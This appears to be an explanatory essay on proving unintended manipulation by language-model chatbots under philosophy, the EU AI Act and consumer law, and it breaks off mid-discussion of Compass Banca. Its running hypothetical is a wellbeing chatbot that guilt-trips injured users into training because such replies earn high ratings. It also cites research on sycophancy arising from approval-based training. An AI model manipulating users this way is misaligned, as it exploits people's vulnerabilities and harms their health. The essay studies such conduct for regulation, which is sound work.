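# Proving that a language model manipulates its users when nobody intended it to

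## What it means for a model to manipulate when nobody intended it

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can influence its users in much the same way as a deliberate manipulator, even when neither the developer who trained it nor the deployer who put it into a product intended it to. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, contain an effects-based test, under which a practice can be unlawful because of what it does or is likely to do, without proof of intent. A regulator who relies on such a test must still show, from transcripts, experiments and records of use, that the system influenced people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning.

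Suppose a company sells a wellbeing chatbot. Its staff build it on a general-purpose language model, instruct it to help people keep up healthy habits, and adjust it using users' ratings of its replies. Most users walk more and sleep better. But when some users mention a sore knee, mainly those who already feel bad about their bodies, the chatbot tells them how disappointed in themselves they will be if they stop now. They keep training and rate the chatbot highly, and a few of them tear a ligament. There is no evidence in the company's documents, code or meetings that anyone chose to have the chatbot reply this way. Did it manipulate those people, and what would an investigator have to establish before saying so?

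### Manipulation and its neighbours

Rational persuasion works through relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes it as succeeding only when the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny; manipulation bypasses that scrutiny or wears it down. How much a person changes her mind therefore doesn't show whether she was manipulated. If a chatbot explains what running does to an inflamed tendon, and this persuades a user to skip a race she has trained for all year, it has changed her behaviour a great deal without manipulating her.

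Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Several definitions in this field treat it as a special case of manipulation, since true statements can also be used to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping a person off a plane by telling her about real, recent crashes.

Coercion restricts a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. An app that threatens to delete a user's training history unless she logs a run today is coercing her, and she can see what it is doing. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe both coercion and persuasion as forthright. Nudging, a term from the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means changing how choices are presented without removing any. Susser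 and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, since it helps people reflect. They think putting healthier food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because it works outside awareness, though it may still be justified.

Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion than these examples suggest, mainly because both can work through emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which work through fear and may tell the smoker nothing new, but are not obviously manipulative. Guilt trips also work through emotion, and most people would call them manipulative. A reviewer who marks every emotional appeal in a transcript as manipulation will therefore mark too many.

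Philosophers define manipulation in roughly three ways: as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each definition doesn't fit some clear cases well. Nagging and peer pressure, for example, need not trick anyone, and their targets usually notice them. Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the standard examples. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, accepts an approximate definition if it picks out the forms that government ought to regulate. An approximate definition is probably enough for gathering evidence, but whether manipulation requires intent needs a definite answer, because that determines whether the wellbeing chatbot is a case of manipulation.

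### Whether manipulation needs intent

Susser and colleagues define manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing" that person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. They call an influence covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Under this definition, the chatbot manipulated users only if someone, or the chatbot itself, intended the hidden influence. The company did not intend it, and there is no agreed way to determine whether the chatbot did. A regulator who adopted this definition could therefore get stuck on the question of intent before considering whether any users were harmed.

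This standard is strict even for human beings. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get another person to do something and be reckless about the means, and need not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children also manipulate people before they can form complicated plans.

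In *(Online) Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Klenk proposes a definition with a weaker mental requirement and no requirement of covertness. An agent acts manipulatively when it aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk called this careless influence. In the more recent *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls his account an indifference view, because "carelessness" made readers picture lazy people when many manipulators are clever and thorough.

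Klenk argues, partly by example, that manipulation need not be hidden. A father repeatedly tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip, knowing what he is doing. Klenk also argues on theoretical grounds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman manipulated a customer would depend on whether the customer happened to see through him, even by a lucky guess. Susser and colleagues reply, in effect, that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That reply does not fit the daughter's case well, because the guilt trip worked on her.

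The chatbot easily meets the indifference condition, because nothing in a process driven by user ratings favours replies that reveal reasons over replies that merely please. It is harder to say who has the aim. If it is the company, which wants people to exercise and keep subscribing, then the indifference is the company's too. Attributing an aim to the model instead reopens the argument about machine minds. Klenk's definition also covers only acting manipulatively. It leaves open what it is to *be* manipulated, although an effects-based test depends mostly on the condition of the user.

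Robert Noggle begins with that condition. In a 1996 paper, he described manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, as when a belief is false or an emotion does not suit the situation. His 2025 "Mistake Account", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, treats manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, one that a person makes against her own better judgement. Noggle brings pressure into the account through akratic choices. A user who feels guilty about resting an injured knee is in a faulty mental state, while one who knows she should rest but runs anyway to make the messages stop is choosing akratically.

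An investigator can look for both of these in users without knowing anything about the inside of the model, so Noggle's approach is the most convenient of the three for an effects-based test. But a chatbot that gets the dose of a supplement wrong also induces a false belief, and few people would call that manipulation. The older definitions excluded honest errors by requiring intent. A definition without intent needs another way to exclude them, and the obvious candidate is regularity, meaning that the replies that induce the mistake keep appearing in just those conversations where the mistake serves whatever the training rewarded.

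The encyclopedia's example is an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It could easily settle on elements that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could respond that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Others say that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, or exert "manipulation-like" influence. One could also blame a designer who took too little care. People who give these answers disagree about the label and whom to blame, but they agree about what happened to the users.

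Researchers who study chatbots have mostly not worried about this dispute, but they have not agreed on a definition either. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies dark patterns in conversation, a term borrowed from web designs that trick or pressure users. It counts strategies "whether intentional or emergent" and looks at their observable impact, because outsiders often cannot tell which kind they are seeing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), by contrast, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A study using that definition would not count a chatbot that pressures people openly.

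### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues laid out four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, rather than choosing a single definition. They also asked how one might measure each dimension in an AI system.

Informally, a system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour raises its reward during training. The formal definition uses a causal diagram that links the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity that training maximises. If a path runs from the decisions through some feature to that quantity, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For the wellbeing chatbot, one such path would run from the reply to the user's guilt, then to another logged session, and then to a high rating.

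Carroll and colleagues describe two ways in which training could lead to manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it. First, language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including novels, forums and sales copy in which people manipulate each other. Developers cannot easily filter this material out, because much of it is subtle. Second, most developers then train the model on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's replies, the developer fits a reward function to their judgements, and the model learns to produce replies that score well. People do not always approve of what serves them. An authoritative tone, for instance, may win approval for a wrong answer.

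In 2023 this was largely an argument about what training could do, but researchers have since tested it by training models with simulated users. Shi and colleagues cite related side effects found by Ibrahim and others, who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability, and more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A developer of a wellbeing chatbot might well train for warmth without intending these effects.

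An incentive alone proves little, because a model may never act on it for lack of data or training. A model can also copy a guilt trip from its training text without any reward for guilt trips. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, to separate systematic patterns from accidents. They deliberately use a minimal definition, under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse designers.

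Intent is hard to infer from behaviour. One proposal, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them, given its own model of the world and its own utility function. But a language model has no utility function that an investigator can look up, and any model of the world it has is implicit in billions of parameters. The transcript does not settle the matter either, because the sentence about being disappointed in oneself reads the same whether the model copied it from a fitness forum or learned that such sentences keep people running.

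Work by Kenton and others on identifying agents suggests a more practical test, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If guilt stops working on a simulated user and the chatbot switches to flattery, with the same effect on how much the user exercises, it appears to be pursuing that effect. If it keeps producing guilt regardless, habit is the better explanation. This test can provide evidence of intent, but there is no agreement on how much adaptation is enough. Dropping intent altogether would make the definition too broad, since a single freak reply during a system's random exploration could then count as manipulation.

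Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. They think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, arguing that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. Neither description fits Klenk's daughter well, because she knows about the influence and does not welcome it, but can still go to New York. Covertness is hard to measure, since users may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether a chatbot influenced them invites them to say yes. It is also unclear what users must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Everyone using the wellbeing app knows that it is meant to get them to exercise, but hardly anyone knows that other people's ratings shaped its reply about the knee.

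Carroll and colleagues quote a definition of harm by Richens and others, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Showing harm therefore requires estimating how she would have changed without the system. Comparing her with her earlier self isn't enough, because people change anyway and many changes are good. One must then decide which differences count as harm. That decision involves values, and it will be contentious for political beliefs or personal ambitions, though less so for an injury such as a torn ligament.

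### Four claims in one accusation

The charge that a chatbot manipulated its users into harmful exercise contains at least four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | In the wellbeing case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a manipulative technique | It answered a report of pain with an appeal to guilt | Transcripts, coded by people or by another model |
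| Behaviour changed | Users trained on days when they would otherwise have rested | A comparison with similar users who did not receive such replies |
| The influence impaired judgement | Guilt crowded out what users knew about their injuries | Tests of what users understood, noticed and weighed |
| Harm followed | Ligaments tore | Medical records, again with a comparison |

Whether a model uses manipulative cues and whether it changes what users believe or do require separate evidence. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model produces manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, from efficacy, how far talking to the model changes people's beliefs or behavior compared with a baseline. In experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Frequent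 appeals to guilt in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that they influenced the user.

Changed behaviour does not prove impaired judgement either. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* rather than manipulative efficacy because a participant who changes her mind may have responded to a good argument in the same conversation. Of the four claims, impaired judgement is the one that separates manipulation from persuasion, and it is the hardest to observe. The chatbot would not count as manipulative if its users had accurate information, weighed the risk to their knees and decided to run.

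The claims also involve two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when the influence fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, whatever she ends up doing. Outcome harm is a bad result, such as an injury or lost money. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but that it causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. If a model uses guilt to get a user to take a daily walk, and she is healthier for it, she has suffered only process harm. Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish damage to a person's interests from damage to her autonomy, and regard the damage to autonomy as the deeper harm.

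Some philosophers deny that manipulation is always regrettable. Cohen thinks it is often harmless and makes social life easier, as when someone soothes a nervous guest by means that have little to do with reasons. This disagreement affects what evidence an evaluator needs. An evaluator who accepts process harm can object to a model based on its replies alone, before the public has used it. A prohibition that depends on significant harm to people, such as the AI Act's, requires evidence that such harm has occurred or is likely.

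### What "caused" means

Three of the four claims are causal, namely that the replies changed behaviour, that they impaired judgement, and that they did harm. Each involves a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person if the replies had been different. Nobody can observe this directly, because a user either received the guilt-laden reply or did not.

Researchers address this by comparing groups, including a baseline group that shows what would have happened without the model or the technique. The groups must also be alike in other respects, which they usually are not when people choose for themselves. People who download a fitness chatbot, for example, may already have been pushing themselves too hard. Randomisation solves this problem. If chance alone decides who gets which version, keen, anxious and injury-prone people will be spread about evenly across large groups,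 and a difference in results larger than chance would produce suggests that the version caused it.

Suppose 3,000 volunteers with minor injuries join a trial and are randomly split into three groups of 1,000. The first group uses the chatbot as sold, the second uses the same chatbot with its appeals to guilt removed, and the third gets a leaflet. After a month, 60 people in the first group have trained through an injury, compared with 40 in the second and 70 in the third. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between people exposed to something and comparable people who were not. The chatbot as sold therefore increases the share of people who train through an injury by two percentage points (6% minus 4%) compared with the chatbot without guilt, but reduces it by one point (6% minus 7%) compared with the leaflet.

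Leaving chance variation aside, both results are correct. The company can say its product is safer than a leaflet, and a regulator can say the appeals to guilt led to 20 additional cases in every thousand users. Which baseline is right depends on the accusation. If the complaint is about a technique, the comparison should remove only that technique. Published experiments do not always do this. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read static information cards that were themselves slanted towards one option. The difference between the groups therefore measures what conversation with the model added to one-sided reading, not what manipulation added to honest advice.

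An average also hides variation. The net 20 cases might be 20 people whom guilt pushed into training and nobody whom it deterred, or 35 whom it pushed and 15 whom it deterred. Even if it deterred nobody, about 40 of the 60 people in the first group would have trained through their injuries anyway, and we can't tell from the totals which 40.

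## What the EU AI Act requires a regulator to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act makes this kind of counterfactual a legal condition. It forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A technique materially distorts behaviour when it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision enough that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

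The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The fullest account of them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), released in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a University of Trento summary of the adopted version, gives the same main conditions for this ban and the same maximum fine as the February text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. A company under investigation can therefore argue that the Commission has misread the Act, and it would have some basis for doing so on the question of intent.

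### From technique to harm

A regulator must first show that the system used a subliminal, deceptive or manipulative technique. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, hardly matter for a chatbot that writes text. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting their cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situation. The wellbeing chatbot's remark that users will be disappointed in themselves contains no obvious falsehood, so "manipulative" fits it better than "deceptive". The choice may not matter much, since the techniques overlap and nobody needs to establish which one a system used, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud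 mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025), a guide by the Danish agency that enforces this ban.

The technique also does not have to be hidden. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. An open guilt trip can therefore count, so a regulator does not have to settle the disagreement between Klenk and Susser and colleagues over whether manipulation must be covert.

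The technique must also impair users' ability to make an informed decision, and the Commission requires a substantial reduction in that ability, not a minor influence. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Hardly any chatbot users know how the system affects them, whether or not it manipulates them. A regulator would therefore have to show that the technique left users less able to decide than they would otherwise have been, not merely that they understood little. As in consumer law, authorities usually assess the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they may consider particular individuals where the manipulation is personalised.

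To find out whether someone would have decided differently, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen suggests comparing what they did with their usual choices, preferences and attitudes. If they would most likely have acted the same way regardless, that counts against material distortion. But this comparison can miss manipulation that keeps people to their habits. The wellbeing chatbot's users normally train, and its appeals to guilt keep them training with sore knees when they would otherwise have rested. Because this matches their routine, the effect shows only when they are compared with similar users who also had sore knees but received no such appeals.

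Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Bruises fall short of the threshold, while a torn ligament, which can take months to heal, probably meets it. It is less clear whether many small harms add up to a significant one. The Commission wants the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case, although it also considers scale. The Danish agency seems to go further. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot poses as a teenager and texts more than 100 parents, asking each to pay a small penalty fare immediately. No single parent loses enough to meet the threshold, but the agency considers their combined losses significant harm. A company could reasonably object that this departs from the Commission's text.

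These elements must also form a causal chain, from the technique to the distorted behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, treats this causal link as a separate condition in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The requirement excludes some very serious harms. The European Commission's first review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk systems, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), concluded that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The EU has since added a separate ban on these systems, which the Commission said would apply from December 2026.

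### "Purposefully manipulative" techniques that nobody chose

"Purposefully manipulative" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation, while "the objective, or the effect" suggests that intent isn't required. Both phrases entered the text during the negotiations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques and were intended to change behaviour. Later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as unintended effects. During the negotiations, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) listed "purposefully manipulative techniques" and "informed decision" among the terms that needed definitions, but the legislators defined neither.

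Under Recital 29, a regulator does not have to prove that a company intended to harm someone, and the word "effect" means it does not have to prove that the company intended to distort her decision. Neither settles whether it must prove that the company intended to use a particular technique on her, which is what "purposefully" seems to describe.

The European Commission interprets the purpose requirement as applying to the technique or the system, rather than to a person. It holds that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, and it lists training data and human feedback as possible causes, the same two that Carroll and colleagues describe. The Commission also accepts that distorting behaviour can be one of the system's own implicit objectives, even if no manual or sales brochure mentions it. If the system has no such objective, it is enough that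 it has the effect of distorting behaviour. A regulator can meet this part of the test by proving that the provider intended the distortion, but doesn't have to.

A company's lawyers could argue that "effect" describes only the distortion, so the regulator must still show that somebody chose a manipulative technique. "Effect" would keep some meaning on this reading, since a company might deliberately use guilt to get people to open an app and unintentionally distort their decisions about injuries. Recital 29 gives the lawyers a little support, because it discusses circumstances in which it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour, which would be odd if intention never mattered. But the recital has a use on either reading, because intention still matters to the "objective" half of the test. The Commission's reading also fits the purpose of the ban better, because a user's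 autonomy suffers just as much when nobody chose the words. It is probably the stronger reading, though the Court of Justice could reject it.

The Danish version of the Act uses *bevidst* ("consciously" or "deliberately"), a stronger word than "purposefully". Even so, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen does not require that the operator consciously wanted the system to use manipulative techniques, since the system may have developed them over time.

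The Act's rules on election influence depend on a system's purpose. AI systems for influencing elections count as high-risk, so they carry extra duties but aren't banned. The European Partnership for Democracy, in *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), quotes guidelines that limit this category to systems specifically intended to affect how people vote or whether they vote. A chatbot that is merely capable of swaying voters falls outside it. The Commission thinks, however, that a capability can be enough for the ban on manipulation to apply.

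### What counts as evidence of an effect

The European Commission requires a "plausible" or "reasonably likely" causal link between technique and behaviour, and sufficient indication that the effect is likely or that the system is capable of producing it. It does not require proof that anyone's behaviour has already changed. An authority can draw on the circumstances of the case, existing scientific knowledge and methods, and available information about how the system affects people's behaviour in real life. It does not have to wait for slow harms, such as those of addiction-like use, to appear. The Commission says that a system's opacity may affect the finding on causation, but not which side this would favour.

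The wellbeing chatbot is a variant of an example in these guidelines. In the Commission's version, the provider means to support a healthy lifestyle, but its chatbot exploits individual vulnerabilities to push people into dangerous activities such as excessive sport without rest or water. If certain users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice, which they would not otherwise have done, and to suffer a heart attack or comparable harm, the ban applies even if the provider intended none of it. The Commission considers it enough that the chatbot can distort certain users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this. The phrase "certain users" helps a regulator, since most customers of the wellbeing app come to no harm. For the sore-knee replies, she could begin with transcripts, research on how people respond to guilt,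 and logs showing who kept training, even if nobody has been injured yet.

"Capable" and "likely" are different standards, however, and the Commission uses them interchangeably. A single transcript can prove that a chatbot is capable of guilt-tripping a user who reports being in pain. How likely it is to distort users' decisions depends on how often it does this and how often they give in. The Commission takes its approach from consumer law, where it treats the two words as equivalent. A company can respond that the AI Act applies "reasonably likely" to the harm but not to the distortion, which suggests that the distortion must actually occur.

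Digitaliseringsstyrelsen appears to agree with that answer. In its guide, a technique must either aim to distort behaviour or have distorted it already. The Danish text of the Act may explain this, because it has *resultat*, "result", where the English has "effect". The agency also expects authorities to need a good deal of evidence to apply the ban where they cannot show actual, direct harm. But the Act bans placing a manipulative system on the market, which a company can do before any member of the public has used it. Under the agency's reading, though not the Commission's, the ban could not apply on the day of the launch if nobody intended the manipulation, because the system would not yet have distorted anyone's behaviour.

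The agency's invented case about the teenager suggests how an authority might reason in practice. The agency adds the facts one at a time. Parents and teenagers text each other constantly, and parents often send money when asked, so neither the conversation nor the request is enough. The agency becomes more confident when the money is to go to an unknown account, and more confident still when the chatbot sends a stream of emotional messages and insists on immediate payment, because a hurried parent may not stop to check. It infers impaired judgement from the messages and from what parents normally do, without a control group or a test of what the parents understood. That inference may be adequate for a crude fraud, but it would be much weaker against a chatbot that gives mostly sensible advice.

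### Vulnerable groups under Article 5(1)(b)

Article 5(1)(b) requires the regulator to prove less than Article 5(1)(a). It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The system must again have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But the regulator doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or prove that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these groups' vulnerabilities already reduce that ability and leave people less able to protect themselves.

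Article 5(1)(b) also omits the words about a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. This omission probably matters less, because a regulator cannot show that a system distorted someone's behaviour without some idea of what the person would otherwise have done, and the Commission interprets distortion in the same way for both bans.

If the injured users of the wellbeing app were fifteen years old and the chatbot exploited their susceptibility to pressure, a regulator could rely on Article 5(1)(b). The provision does not cover adults merely because they feel bad about their bodies. Nor does it cover people merely because they are lonely, since the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone may experience rather than as a specific social or economic situation. A regulator who believes that a companion chatbot offering friendship or romance exploits lonely adults therefore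 has to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and prove impaired judgement.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require intent, but what the provider knew can still decide a case. The Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. In its view, a system that disadvantages poor people by accident, because of biased training data, does not automatically exploit them. It does if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, but fails to correct it.

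### What falls outside the ban

Because violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. It excludes lawful persuasion, which it says may appeal to emotions as well as reason. To qualify, a system must be open about its objectives and how it works, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people free to evaluate it. Consent can also matter. For example, an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language if its users know about them and freely agree. A system that complies with other laws, such as those on data protection, is less likely to be found manipulative. The Commission does not regard ordinary advertising as manipulative in itself.

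An investigator can learn little about a particular conversation from some of these criteria. A company can publish an exemplary privacy notice and still sell a chatbot that makes users feel guilty when they report pain. For the sore-knee replies, it matters more whether the chatbot helped users weigh the injury, for instance by explaining what another run might do to the knee.

Manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm also falls outside the ban. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. They may suffer some temporary stress and discomfort, but the benefit to their health outweighs it. Process harm, as Akbulut and colleagues call it, is therefore not enough for the ban to apply. The wellbeing company would surely compare its own product with this chatbot. The comparison is fair for users who walk more and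 sleep better, but not for those whom the company's product pushes into training on an injured knee.

The most important exception for unintended manipulation covers "merely incidental" behaviour. The Commission does not count this as a purposefully manipulative technique, as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. It does not define "incidental", but the term presumably covers a chatbot that produces a guilt trip once in a million conversations, and not one that does so whenever users mention pain because such replies earn good ratings. Similarly, hallucinations (false statements made up by the model) may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas. The Commission names health as one of these areas, so this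 allowance is unlikely to help a wellbeing company much.

### Whether fault comes back

When the European Commission explains how to judge whether harm is reasonably likely under Article 5(1)(a), it treats two factors as particularly relevant: whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether they took appropriate measures against it. Neither factor appears in the Article's text. The Commission also excludes harm from outside factors that the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression over events in her private life.

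Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot to similar people, and it causes the same injuries. One company tested it carefully before launch and added a filter for appeals to guilt, but the filter didn't work. The other did nothing. A test based only on effects would treat the two companies alike. Under the Commission's approach, the first has a defence, at least if the behaviour was incidental, and the second has none. This approach resembles negligence law, under which people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

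The Commission asks for "appropriate" measures, not effective ones, so reasonable care can protect a provider even when its product does harm. The Commission's approach can be defended as a test of effects, but that defence doesn't explain why a company whose filter failed should be protected. On this reading, safeguards are evidence about effects, because a filter that works makes harm less likely and a company that has tested its product can say by how much. The standard is also objective, since it depends on what a provider could have foreseen and not on what it did foresee. The exclusion of outside factors can be read as a rule about causation, because the chatbot doesn't cause the harm that comes from a bereavement.

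Under the guidelines, then, fault still matters, though in a weaker form than intent. A regulator who follows them should collect evidence about the provider as well as the users, including what it tested, what complaints it received and what it changed afterwards. Providers will often struggle to plead ignorance, because the Commission has warned in its guidelines since February 2025 that training on human feedback can teach a system to manipulate. The guidelines use a wellbeing chatbot that recommends too much exercise as an example, so the seller of such a chatbot would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. A regulator could also challenge the Commission's approach and argue that fault belongs in the calculation of the fine, since Article 99(7) of the Act already lists the intentional or negligent character of an infringement among the factors to consider.

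### Standards of proof, fines and the start of enforcement

The Act sets no standard of proof for these cases. An authority has to show a "plausible causal link", but national procedural rules determine how convinced it must be before it imposes a fine. Those rules also determine much of how authorities gather evidence, and whether an authority or a court imposes the fine.

In Denmark, a guide from the agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen requires proof, with a predominant degree of probability, that the person would not have made the decision without the AI system's influence. This sounds like "more likely than not" and is clearly a higher standard than "plausible". A bill in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, listed breaches of Article 5 under its penal provisions, punishable by a fine. If such a case went to a criminal court, the court would presumably require more certainty than the agency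 does. The same transcripts and experiments could then be enough proof in one member state but not in another.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The rules on enforcement took effect only on 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities can now open cases on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case affects other member states, the authority must inform them and the Commission, which can decide under a common procedure whether the practice falls under the ban.

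The company that trained the underlying language model may have separate duties. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, commits signatories with the most capable models to assess and reduce several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The commitments apply without proof that anybody suffered harm, but the definition fits a political influence campaign much better than a fitness chatbot that injures a few customers. In the wellbeing case, the code would be useful to a regulator mainly because the model developer's test results could help to show what the wellbeing company might have foreseen.

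### Companion chatbots in the May 2026 review

In its May 2026 review, the European Commission considered whether existing rules cover chatbots that offer companionship or mental support. One member state had asked about self-help chatbots that companies present as wellbeing tools rather than medical devices, and many respondents to a public consultation raised similar concerns. The Commission answered that the most harmful of these products may fall under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). Most others do not fit any high-risk category unless they have features such as emotion recognition. Some meet the definition of a medical device and face stricter rules.

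Under the AI Act, a wellbeing chatbot can therefore be either illegal or subject to almost no specific duties beyond telling users that they are talking to a machine. This means regulators must rely heavily on the ban. The ban is also harder to apply because the Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems do not cover such a chatbot, so an investigator may find that the company kept few useful logs.

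The Commission proposed no change to the rules for these chatbots, mainly because it had too little evidence. Member states told it they had no practical experience with the bans and few concrete cases. The Commission also searched 3,791 reports of AI incidents, but the summaries were often too brief to show whether Article 5 covered what had happened. It decided to monitor companion and mental-support chatbots and collect more evidence. It scheduled its next review for 2026, the year national authorities gained the power to enforce the ban.

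## How consumer law judges likely effects

Consumer law judged companies' practices by their likely effects long before the AI Act existed. Both the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and the rules that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces let an authority stop a practice without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The authority must show how an ordinary customer would probably react, and often can without an experiment.

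### The average consumer

Under the Directive, a practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive average consumers about certain key matters, and so leads or is likely to lead them to make a purchase or other "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the overall presentation of an offer can be enough to mislead. The Directive also bans aggressive practices, which work through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Article 11 requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

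The Court of Justice applied this strictly in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so he paid two providers at once. The Court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the mistake was honest and harmed only one person.

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", though courts also allow for differences of language, culture and social setting. Under Recital 18 of the Directive, national courts must use their own judgement, rather than a statistical test, to decide how such a person would typically react. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about egg packaging, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a consumer survey if they found this judgement particularly difficult, but left them to decide what percentage of misled consumers would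 justify a ban.

A judge could therefore read the wellbeing chatbot's replies and decide, without a survey, how a reasonably careful user with a sore knee would take them. But under the same standard, a practice that distorts only the behaviour of people less careful than the average is not unfair, unless one of the Directive's rules for particular groups applies. So a regulator could lose even if an experiment showed beyond doubt that guilt-laden replies influence a few credulous users.

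### Compass Banca

In *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024, the Court of Justice considered whether the average consumer has cognitive biases, and what follows if so. The Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with optional insurance against unrelated risks, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. The Italian competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as one inseparable offer, and attributed this to framing, the tendency of people's choices to depend on how options are presented.

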